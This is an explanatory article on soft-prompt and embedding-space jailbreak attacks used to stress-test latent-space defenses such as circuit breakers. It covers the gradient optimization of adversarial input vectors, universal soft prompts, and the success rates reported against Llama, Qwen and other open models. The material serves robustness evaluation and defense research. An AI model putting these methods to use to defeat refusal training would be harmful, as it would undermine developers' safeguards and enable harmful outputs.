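# Embedding-space and soft-prompt attacks as worst-case tests of latent-space jailbreak defenses

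## What is an attack on input embeddings, and which defenses is it used to test?

A language model receives a prompt as vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. An embedding-space attack changes these vectors directly. The attacker leaves the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) unchanged and uses gradients to adjust some of the input numbers until the model gives an answer that its developers trained it to withhold. The resulting input corresponds to no text, so nobody can type it, but anyone with a copy of the model can feed it in. Since 2023, researchers have used these attacks to test how robust certain safety measures are, especially a family of defenses that act on a model's internal computations rather than its text.

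### From text to output

A program called a tokenizer splits a prompt such as "Name a river in France" into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, which is that token's row in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. A prompt of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix of $n$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$, the length of one embedding, is often several thousand.

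The matrix then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, mixing in information from the other positions. These vectors are the activations. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the process again until an answer such as "The Loire" is complete.

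A text attack enters at the start of this path. The attacker rewords the request, wraps it in a story or appends a string of odd characters, and the tokenizer handles the result like any other prompt. An embedding-space attack enters just after the table lookup. The attacker places a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, next to the embeddings of the request, and these vectors need not match any row of the table. An activation edit comes later. The prompt can be ordinary, and the attacker changes the vectors between layers, for instance by adding a direction that makes the model less likely to refuse.

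A text attacker can only choose among rows of the embedding table, which rules out the most efficient search method, following the gradient directly. A gradient gives, for each input number, the small change that would make a chosen answer more likely. An attacker can make such changes to a vector but not to a token, since no word lies a tiny step away from "river". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason gradient attacks are harder on language models than on image classifiers, whose pixels an attacker can adjust freely. The best-known workaround, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose token swaps and then tries them out, but it is slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes.

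Papers use overlapping names for these attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) classes soft prompts as "representation-space" attacks, in contrast to "data-space" attacks made of text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) defines a "latent-space attack" as a modification of hidden activations, which fits activation edits better than soft prompts. The distinction matters because a soft prompt has to work through every layer of the model, including the ones a defense has altered, while an activation edit can be applied after those layers.

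### Refusals, jailbreaks and access

Developers use refusal training to teach chat models to recognize and decline harmful requests. They train the model further on human preferences or on examples of good and bad answers, and it learns to refuse many such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request anyway.

The jailbreaks a person can attempt depend on their access to the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where a user can also see the weights, activations and gradients and can fine-tune the model. Most people have black-box access to commercial models, or close to it, because they use an application programming interface (API) or a chat window that accepts text and perhaps images. An embedding-space attack needs gradients to find its vectors and a way to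 insert them into the model, and a text interface provides neither.

Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate level of access, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any procedure they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. An auditor with this access could mount an embedding-space attack on a proprietary model without the company handing the model over.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has permanent white-box access to it, and no provider can monitor or cut off their use. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these models are only several months behind closed ones in capability.

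### Counting successes

Researchers summarize an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. HarmBench, the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues built, is a common way to measure it. It holds 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images. The procedure has three steps: the attack produces inputs for each behavior, the model under test answers them, and a classifier marks each answer as a success or a failure. For one behavior $y$ and $N$ attack inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

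$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the classifier finds the behavior in the answer and 0 if not. Even the cutoff matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens could move the ASR in earlier set-ups by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512.

Their rule counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did it badly, for example by writing code that would not run. This keeps a model's safety separate from its skill, since otherwise a weak model would look safe merely because it is incompetent. The ASR therefore measures how often refusal fails, not how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

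The classifier $c$, or judge, is a language model, and its mistakes affect every ASR. For most behaviors, HarmBench uses a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared this judge with majority votes of human raters on 596 answers and found a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. It catches nearly all harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flags is harmless. Three general chat models that Gao prompted to act as judges had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65, so the same set of answers could produce a low or a high ASR depending on the judge.

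*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of automated judges. It uses 6,642 human labels for answers that five kinds of attack, including plain requests, drew from four open models. On a balanced sample of these answers, four judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on average. The team labeled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the near-chance accuracy describes the hard cases and not a whole evaluation. These errors still matter when testing attacks, because an attacker who gets many tries per request has many chances to collect a false positive. After multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision, the team found that the attack with the best reported score in one comparison became the worst. The study did not cover models with special defenses, but it warns that circuit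 breakers, which make a model produce gibberish when it starts on something harmful, may make judges even less accurate.

### Defenses that work inside the model

Many safety measures work outside the model, such as filters that check the prompt or the answer. A soft prompt can't test an input filter because it contains no text to check. It can test latent-space defenses, which change or read the model's activations. These defenses come in two kinds.

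Some latent-space defenses change the model's weights through further training. For example, circuit breakers train the model to disrupt the activations behind harmful output, and latent adversarial training (LAT) trains it to behave well while its activations are perturbed. Other defenses leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs. For example, activation steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen refusal, and a probe, which is a small classifier, reads the activations and stops the answer if they look harmful.

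Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the internal representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that caused it, so a defense aimed at that representation should hold against attacks its designers never thought of. If so, the form of the input should not matter, and a soft prompt is a fair test of the defense. It is also the hardest possible test at the input, because an attacker can choose any vectors, including the rows of the embedding table that make up text prompts. If no sequence of 20 vectors could jailbreak a model on a given request, then no text of 20 tokens in the same place could either.

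Nobody can check every sequence of vectors, so researchers run a search. When the search fails, the model may be robust or the search may be poor, and researchers can't tell which from the attack success rate alone.

### From tuning method to attack

Soft prompts began as a way to adapt a model to a task by training only a few parameters. The usual method at the time was to retrain all of a model's weights for each task and store a separate copy each time. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead froze the weights of Google's T5 models. They embedded the input text as a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows, put a matrix $P_e$ with $p$ rows of free numbers in front of it, and trained only $P_e$, so that the combined input $[P_e; X_e]$ would make the right answer more likely. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt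 of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. With a longer prompt of 100 vectors, the method matched full retraining of that model on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Lester and colleagues could not make sense of the vocabulary entries nearest to the learned vectors, apart from some traces of the words the vectors had started from.

By 2021, researchers knew that a few optimized input vectors could redirect a frozen model about as well as retraining could, but nobody proposed this as an attack on safety training until two years later. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to attack research focusing mostly on methods that would transfer to closed models such as ChatGPT. APIs to those models usually require text, and different models have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation found on one does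 not directly work on another. They argue that people can do plenty of harm without a closed model. Someone who wants to spread disinformation or run a troll bot can download an open model and attack it locally.

Their attack relies on the tendency of chat models to carry on in the same vein once they have begun with an agreeing phrase. The attacker picks a target opening, such as "Sure, here is", and optimizes the embeddings until the model produces it. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, this took 8.8 forward and backward passes on average and succeeded on every request in the test set. The attack was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the day. Success here means that the model produced the agreeing opening, which is a weaker result than a complete harmful answer, and Schwinn and colleagues saw some answers derail into repetition.

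Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) later studied the attack more fully in *Soft Prompt Threats*. To test the worst case, they put no limit on how far the vectors could move from real embeddings. A single soft prompt, optimized on part of a list of harmful requests, also worked on most of the held-out requests, and finding one took less computation than retraining the model to drop its refusals. They also attacked models trained to forget certain facts, one released by others and some they had trained themselves, and recovered some of the facts.

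The attack has since become routine. The TamperBench suite runs it as one of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 with circuit breakers and with LAT. Hossain and colleagues report that each model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The most damaging attack was typically a form of retraining, so this result is more about open-weight models in general than about soft prompts.

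Few researchers regard the attack as realistic for the models most people use. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against an embedding-space attack and reported its success rate alongside those of other attacks, but called it "an unrealistically strong threat model" for language models. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the same defended models with a modified version in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They describe the attack in nearly the same words, but only for proprietary models, and say it matters mostly for open ones. They still recommend it as a sanity check on any defense that claims to be robust. The two teams' success rates for the same models differ by more than 80 percentage points.

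Casper and colleagues give a reason to care about such numbers even for a model available only through an API. An evaluator who has tried the stronger attack and failed can give a stronger assurance about weaker ones. But their evidence that robustness inside the network goes with robustness at the input comes from image models, where an attacker can also change the input freely. An outside attacker on a language model can choose only tokens, so a defense that fails against unconstrained vectors might still hold against any text a person could type.

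## How does the optimization find a soft prompt that works?

Finding a soft prompt is much like training a neural network. In training, software repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, computes how each weight contributes to that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An embedding-space attack runs the same loop but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a handful of input vectors instead. The standard method comes from *Soft Prompt Threats*, and most later papers copy or modify it.

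### The loss and the update rule

Schwinn and colleagues start from a request that the model refuses. As a harmless example, suppose it refuses to name a river in France. The tokens of the request become a matrix $e$ with $n$ rows and $D$ columns, and the attacker appends a soft prompt $e_{adv}$ with $k$ more rows. The target string, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, is again an agreeing opening, here "Sure, here is a river in France:". The target stops before the river's name, which the model has to supply, so the attacker doesn't need to know one.

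The loss is the cross-entropy of the target, which is low when the model is likely to produce it:

$$\mathcal{L}(e_{adv}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P\big(y_j \mid e \,\|\, e_{adv},\; y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one matrix follows the other. $P$ is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the $j$-th target token after processing the request, the soft prompt and the earlier target tokens. If the model assigned probability 1 to every target token, the loss would be zero.

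A backward pass through the network then gives the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, a matrix of the same shape as the soft prompt. Each entry shows how fast the loss would rise if that number in the soft prompt went up. The attacker moves every number the opposite way:

$$e_{adv}^{\,t+1} = e_{adv}^{\,t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(e_{adv}^{\,t})\big)$$

Here $t$ is the iteration number and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, replacing the entry with $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 if it is exactly zero). Each step updates all $k$ vectors at once, whereas GCG swaps one token at a time.

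Schwinn and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.001$ and soft prompts of 1, 5 or 20 vectors. They started from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks, after finding that the starting point made little difference. They ran the jailbreak experiments for 200 iterations, generating an answer from the model and checking it every ten iterations.

### One update by hand

Imagine a model whose embeddings have two numbers each and which can only reply "Sure" or "Sorry". It represents the request for a river as the vector $r = (-1, 1)$. The attacker appends one vector $p$, starting at the embedding of an exclamation mark, $(0.5, 0)$. The model adds the two vectors to get $h = r + p$ and computes a score

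$$s = 2h_1 - 0.5h_2, \qquad P(\text{Sure}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s)}.$$

At the start $h = (-0.5, 1)$, so $s = -1.5$. The model outputs "Sure" with probability 0.182, and the loss is $-\ln 0.182 \approx 1.70$.

For this model the gradient of the loss with respect to $p$ is $-(1 - P)\cdot(2, -0.5)$, which comes to about $(-1.64, 0.41)$. Its signs are $(-1, +1)$. With a step size of 0.1, the new vector is

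$$p = (0.5, 0) - 0.1 \cdot (-1, 1) = (0.6, -0.1).$$

The score rises to $-1.25$, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.22, and the loss falls to 1.50. Each further step adds 0.25 to the score. After seven steps the soft prompt is at $(1.2, -0.7)$ and the score is positive, so "Sure" is now the more likely reply.

A text attacker facing the same model would need a word whose embedding satisfies $2p_1 - 0.5p_2 > 2.5$, and the vocabulary may not contain one. A soft prompt doesn't have to match any word's embedding, so the attacker can move it to a point that satisfies the inequality. The update uses the same arithmetic in a real model, but the score depends on the input through dozens of layers and the slope changes at every point, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after each step.

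### Why signed steps, and why no size limit

Schwinn and colleagues tried plain gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient by its length, momentum, the Adam optimizer, and signed gradients. They kept signed gradients because these were the most stable in their trials, but they don't explain why these were more stable.

The toy model suggests a reason. Its gradient is proportional to $1 - P$, so by the time the model assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.99, a plain gradient step is about eighty times smaller than the first one. A step size that suits the start of the search is therefore far too small at the end. In a real model, gradients also vary between requests and between positions in the soft prompt. Signed steps avoid the problem because they move every number by exactly $\alpha$ each time. The drawback is that the search never quite converges, and numbers that hardly matter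 move as far as the ones that do.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify (2026) made small, size-limited edits to the embeddings of HarmBench requests that three open models had refused. A single signed step broke 12.6% of these refusals on Qwen3-4B, 24.5% on Qwen2.5-3B and 18.6% on Llama 2, compared with 9.7%, 6.1% and 10.0% for a single unsigned step. The comparison isn't clean, since the two methods measure the size of an edit differently, and the gap on Qwen3-4B is within the margin of error. Taking ten steps helped much more than the choice of step, raising the rates to between 35.6% and 72.1%.

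Those edits had a size limit. Attacks on image classifiers usually have one too, so that a person won't notice the change. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit for their worst-case test. With a limit, the test could miss failures, since a model that withstands small changes may fail under larger ones.

In practice, their settings of 200 steps of 0.001 still prevent any number in the soft prompt from moving by more than 0.2. Most attacks needed far less. On average the model produced the agreeing opening after nine iterations, and by then no number had moved by more than 0.009. Schwinn and colleagues left open whether the distance a soft prompt has to move indicates how robust a model is.

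### One request or many

An individual attack solves the problem afresh for each request. It suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can be made to answer one particular question. A universal attack looks for one soft prompt that works across $N$ requests, by minimizing the average of their losses:

$$\min_{e_{adv}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i(e_{adv})$$

Each $\mathcal{L}_i$ has its own request and target string. A universal soft prompt is more useful to a malicious user, who can append it to a new request without computing more gradients.

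Schwinn and colleagues trained a universal soft prompt on 130 harmful requests, 25% of their list, and tested it on the other 75%. They compared it with fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 examples from a set of red-teaming conversations. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the held-out requests. The soft prompt matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. Fifty steps is a short fine-tuning run, so the result is better evidence that the attack needs few resources than that it beats fine-tuning in general.

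These figures come from the first version of the paper, in February 2024, where an answer counted as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "Sorry". In the version published later that year, Schwinn and colleagues switched to HarmBench's requests and judge. The embedding attack then reached a 100% success rate on all five models in the main comparison, though it took ten times as many iterations on the two with circuit breakers. On Llama 2, one text attack also reached 100%, and the other three reached between 0.5% and 34.5%.

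### Checking more than once

The 100% figures count a request as broken if any of 20 outputs, spread over the optimization, was harmful. In the first version of the paper, an individual attack on Llama 2 with 20 vectors succeeded on 68.5% of requests when the researchers judged only the answer at the first iteration that triggered the target string, and on all requests when they counted any harmful output along the way.

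So for nearly a third of the requests, the model began with the agreeing opening and still didn't give a harmful answer. The target string is only a proxy for such an answer. Making it highly probable gets the model to the point where an answer could begin, but what follows depends on the particular soft prompt. Twenty checks give the attacker twenty slightly different soft prompts to try.

Repeated sampling also helps when the input stays the same, because a model usually picks its tokens at random from a distribution. If an input has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, twenty independent tries will produce at least one about 64% of the time. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) modified existing text attacks to spend less compute on optimizing the prompt and more on sampling answers. This raised attack success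 rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. They also found that many common optimization strategies barely change how harmful the outputs are, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of optimization comes from repeated tries. They tested only text attacks, so the gain may be different for soft prompts.

An evaluator who wants to know if a model can be made to give an answer should count any success, but someone estimating what an attacker gets from a single attempt should count only the final one.

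### Overfitting, and why more vectors can hurt

One would expect a longer soft prompt to be a stronger attack. It has more free numbers, and an attacker could always leave the extra ones where they started. Sometimes it is stronger. The first version of *Soft Prompt Threats* gives these success rates, in percent:

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, individual, first agreeing reply | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
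| Llama 2, individual, any of 20 checks | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2, universal, same requests as in training, last iteration | 79.4 | 88.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama 2, universal, unseen requests, last iteration | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Vicuna, universal, same requests as in training, last iteration | 85.4 | 87.1 | 71.2 |

On Llama 2, more vectors help on the requests the attacker optimized on, but the 20-vector attack does much worse than the single-vector attack on unseen requests. On Vicuna, a chat model with weaker safety training, the 20-vector attack does worse even on the requests it was optimized on.

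This is usually called overfitting. Twenty vectors for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 contain 81,920 free numbers, and the attacker fits them to a few dozen target tokens per request. Many settings of those numbers make the target likely. Some get the model to go along with the request, while others push it into a strange state where it produces the target and then repetitive or off-topic text. The loss doesn't distinguish between these cases because it is computed only on the target. A universal attack can also overfit to features of its 130 training requests that other requests lack.

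Other results fit this account. In every scenario, soft prompts from the last iteration did worse than earlier ones. When success at any of the 20 checks counted, universal soft prompts of 5 and 20 vectors did slightly better against Llama 2 on unseen requests after training on 25% of the list than on 50%. Schwinn and colleagues think this is because less data meant fewer optimization steps. In their separate experiments on recovering deleted facts, single vectors also beat longer soft prompts. They appended new vectors rather than editing the request's own because they feared that editing would overfit and spoil the text.

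The pattern isn't perfectly regular. With half the list used for training, Llama 2's last-iteration rates on unseen requests were 90.8%, 67.3% and 79.6% for 1, 5 and 20 vectors, which looks partly like noise. The loss still gives some guidance, since lower loss went with more toxic answers in a universal attack on Llama 2. Because a single long run with a large soft prompt can miss a weakness that a shorter one finds, an evaluator should try several soft-prompt lengths and stop at several points before concluding that a model resisted.

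### Editing the request itself

Two papers from 2026 edit the vectors of the request. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, append nothing. They adjust the embeddings $E$ of the existing prompt tokens, and add a penalty for drifting from the original embeddings $E^{(0)}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(y \mid E) + \lambda\, \|E - E^{(0)}\|_2^2$$

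$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the target string, and $\lambda$, set to 0.0001, controls how strongly the penalty pulls the prompt back. The attack uses Adam instead of signed steps. Each pass takes 100 iterations. If the answer still contains a refusal phrase, the attack starts again from the original embeddings with a longer target that adds a numbered list or a heading to the agreeing opening. The attack makes up to four passes per prompt.

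The edits are so small that replacing each edited vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table recovers the original prompt word for word. Li and colleagues call the attack invisible at the prompt surface, which is true of a log that records the nearest tokens. The attack doesn't help anyone who can only type, since the recovered text is the request the model already refused.

The method and an appended soft prompt were both tested on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. The success rates below are in percent. Under "keyword", an answer counts as a success if it contains no refusal phrase. Under "judges", it counts if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both called it harmful.

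| Model | Appended, keyword | Appended, judges | Edited, keyword, after pass 1 | Edited, keyword, after pass 4 | Edited, judges, after pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70 | 46 | 48 | 71 | 79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41 | 49 | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 18 | 19 | 39 | 73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 18 | 62 | 88 | 76 |

According to the judges, the edited prompts do better than the appended soft prompt on every model, and they also do better on HarmBench (38–50% against 17–39%). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that editing the request in place works better than appending to it, but the table doesn't isolate that effect, because the appended soft prompt got one pass and the edited prompt got up to four. By keyword count, editing was behind after a single pass on three of the four models and level on the other. Keyword counts are crude, but Li and colleagues give no judge scores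 for single passes, so a fair reading is that the combination of editing, longer targets and retries beats one attempt at an appended soft prompt.

The gap between the columns also matters for interpreting the 2024 results. On Llama-3.2, 83% of the appended soft prompts got past the keyword check, but only 18% led to an answer that both judges called harmful. Answers that pass the check can be empty lists, endless repetition, or off-topic text. For example, Llama 2 once answered an edited request about explosives with flour, water and baking soda. The check can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer ends with a warning that contains a word like "illegal".

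Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, combine the two approaches. They put a learned soft prompt in front of the prompt and also let some of the prompt's own embeddings change, with a penalty on both for moving far. Their objective drops the single target string. It takes the average log-probability of a set of openings $A$ that lead into an answer and subtracts the average for a set of refusals $R$:

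$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y \in A} \log P(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y \in R} \log P(y)$$

The objective rewards soft prompts that make refusals less likely and one agreeing phrase more likely. Wu and colleagues add or subtract a term proportional to the length of the gradient. Subtracting it steers the search toward flat regions, where small changes don't spoil the attack. This raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B by about five percentage points over the same search without the term. Adding it steers the search toward places where small changes flip the model between refusing and answering. The search takes 200 Adam steps in each case.

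Wu and colleagues report high success rates on newer models, but they test text prompts. They convert each optimized input back into words before testing it, which loses some of the effect. Their starting prompts were also already jailbreaks, written by a model they had trained for the purpose. Optimization raised the success rate from 21.4% to 61.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.4% to 71.6% on Qwen3.5-9B.

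### How much of the work do the gradients do?

An attack success rate means little without knowing what the model does when nobody attacks it. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, ran the appended soft prompt on six open models alongside two simpler methods. In one they just asked. In the other they added random noise to the embeddings of the request, let the model answer, and repeated this with fresh noise until it gave a harmful answer. The noise needs no gradients, only a noise level that suits the model, which they found by trying several on a few requests. They used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench and counted a request as broken if any run produced a harmful answer:

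| Model | Just asking (%) | Soft prompt (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |

The last two models had almost no defenses to break. Mistral-7B was less likely to give a harmful answer with the soft prompt than with a plain request, as expected if the optimization sometimes makes a model that would otherwise comply produce junk.

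The soft prompt and the plain request had 20 runs per request, but the noise column allows more. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise broke 93% of requests within 20 runs, slightly fewer than the soft prompt, and the hardest request took 160 runs. Several of the requests that only noise could break were fairly mild, such as a treatment plan for someone with schizophrenia or a bot that recommends stocks.

Even so, the gradient attack is not finding the worst case on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the lowest success rate for plain requests, because random noise does better there. The gradient attack succeeded 58% of the time, and the noise results show that inputs that break the other 42% exist and aren't hard to find by chance. Dubey and colleagues didn't test any latent-space defense. Random noise might do much worse against a model trained to resist changes to its activations, but it takes so little compute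 that an evaluator may as well run it alongside the soft prompt.

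## How do circuit breakers work, and what robustness was first reported?

A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to disrupt such an answer while the model is writing it. They train the model with representation rerouting (RR), where "representation" means the model's activations.

### Two sets of training examples

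RR needs a circuit breaker set, which contains text the model should become unable to write, and a retain set, which contains text it should handle as before. Suppose a developer never wants a model to name French rivers. The circuit breaker set would hold exchanges where a user asks for a river and the model names the Loire. The retain set would hold ordinary conversations, ideally including some about French mountains, so that the model can still discuss the rest of French geography.

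To build the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests, which they planned to use for testing. Their retain set combined UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a list of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

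Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, which complicates RR training. RR has to elicit the activations behind a harmful answer, but a harmful request may elicit the ones behind a refusal instead. The team therefore added examples containing only the harmful answer, without the request, which cut the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also put refusals in the retain set so that RR wouldn't damage Llama-3's existing refusals. Without refusals in the retain set, the ASR was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model scored 7.7 instead of 8.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

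### The rerouting loss and the retain loss

During training, the software keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both models on the same text. Call the original model's activation $r_o(x)$ and the activation of the model in training $r_{cb}(x)$. For a text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_o(x_s),\, r_{cb}(x_s))\big), \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

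The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the original model's activation for the Loire answer is $(3, 4)$. The rerouting loss then depends on the new model's activation as follows:

| Activation in the new model | Dot product with $(3, 4)$ | Cosine | Rerouting loss |
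|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$, before training | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| $(5, 0)$ | 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $(4, -3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, -5)$ | −20 | −0.8 | 0 |

The loss is zero at a right angle and at any larger angle, so it doesn't push the activation any further. The length of the vector doesn't affect the loss either, so $(40, -30)$ also has a loss of zero. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker had fired, although the training doesn't require this.

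For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|r_o(x_r) - r_{cb}(x_r)\|_2$$

If the original activation for "What is the capital of France?" is $(3, 4)$ and the new model's is $(3, 4.5)$, the retain loss is 0.5. The loss depends on both the length and direction of the activations, so it is zero only when they match exactly.

Zou and colleagues chose a right angle because they wanted the new activation to be as useless as possible for writing the harmful answer. RMU, an earlier method for making models forget hazardous knowledge, instead pushes activations toward a fixed random direction. In their tests, RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, it gave a lower average ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but its MT-Bench score was also lower (7.1 against 7.5). In *Representation Bending for Large Language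 Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) later trained Llama-3 with both methods. RMU lowered the average score on eight capability tests from 67.1 to 54.8, while RR lowered it only to 66.6.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer, so a model with circuit breakers often produces gibberish rather than a refusal.

### The schedule, the adapters and the layers

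Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change with the step number $t$ out of $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with $\alpha = 10$ for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. On Llama-3, the rerouting loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with almost none. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. With the toy values of 0.6 for the cosine and 0.5 for the drift, the drift makes up about a fifth of the total loss at the halfway point and nearly half at the end. The early steps therefore mostly disrupt the harmful activations, and later steps put increasing weight on keeping the other activations unchanged.

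The training leaves the original weights unchanged and learns low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16, the size Yousefpour and colleagues used in their versions, has 131,072. Zou and colleagues chose adapters because they found that this made training more stable and better preserved the model's ordinary behavior.

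Circuit-breaker training computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, on both the request and the answer, and put adapters in every layer from 0 to 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. Both models have 32 layers, so the upper third of each network is unchanged. The defense passes those layers activations they can't use, but it doesn't remove whatever they contribute to a harmful answer. An input that restored usable activations at layer 20 could therefore still produce a harmful answer.

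Zou and colleagues gave the original and the defended Llama-3 the same opening words of a harmful answer and compared their activations. The activations still matched at layer 5, but from layer 10 upward their cosine similarity fell sharply while the models were still reading the supplied words, before they had generated anything. On Mistral, when the researchers disguised the key word by putting hyphens between its letters, the activations diverged only after the model had begun to generate text. They call this a common pattern under attack, in which the model starts the harmful answer and then turns to nonsense before it reveals anything useful.

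### Why the defense might hold against any attack

Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic. They argue that a defense that recognizes bad prompts or trains on known attacks has to anticipate every wording an attacker might invent, whereas harmful answers are a smaller and better-defined set. The model also has to write its answer token by token, so an attacker must keep control through every step, and the defense can interrupt at any of them. They therefore claim that a defense aimed at the activations should also stop unforeseen attacks.

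The claim assumes that harmful output always passes through activations the training covered. RR moves the activations for a finite sample of text, the circuit breaker set, and relies on the change carrying over to other topics, phrasings and kinds of attack.

The team's own experiments show that robustness varies with the kinds of harm covered in training. They split the training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was robust in its own category. In the other categories, robustness depended on how close the test category was to the training one, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category.

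Evidence on other kinds of attack is mixed. In support of the assumption, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that models' activations often reflect harmful content while the models are writing it, even when the prompt hid the harm. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far the average pointed in a direction associated with harmful content. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed this signal in the prompt, but it was strong in the answer. With CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, the signal was much weaker in both the prompt and the answer.

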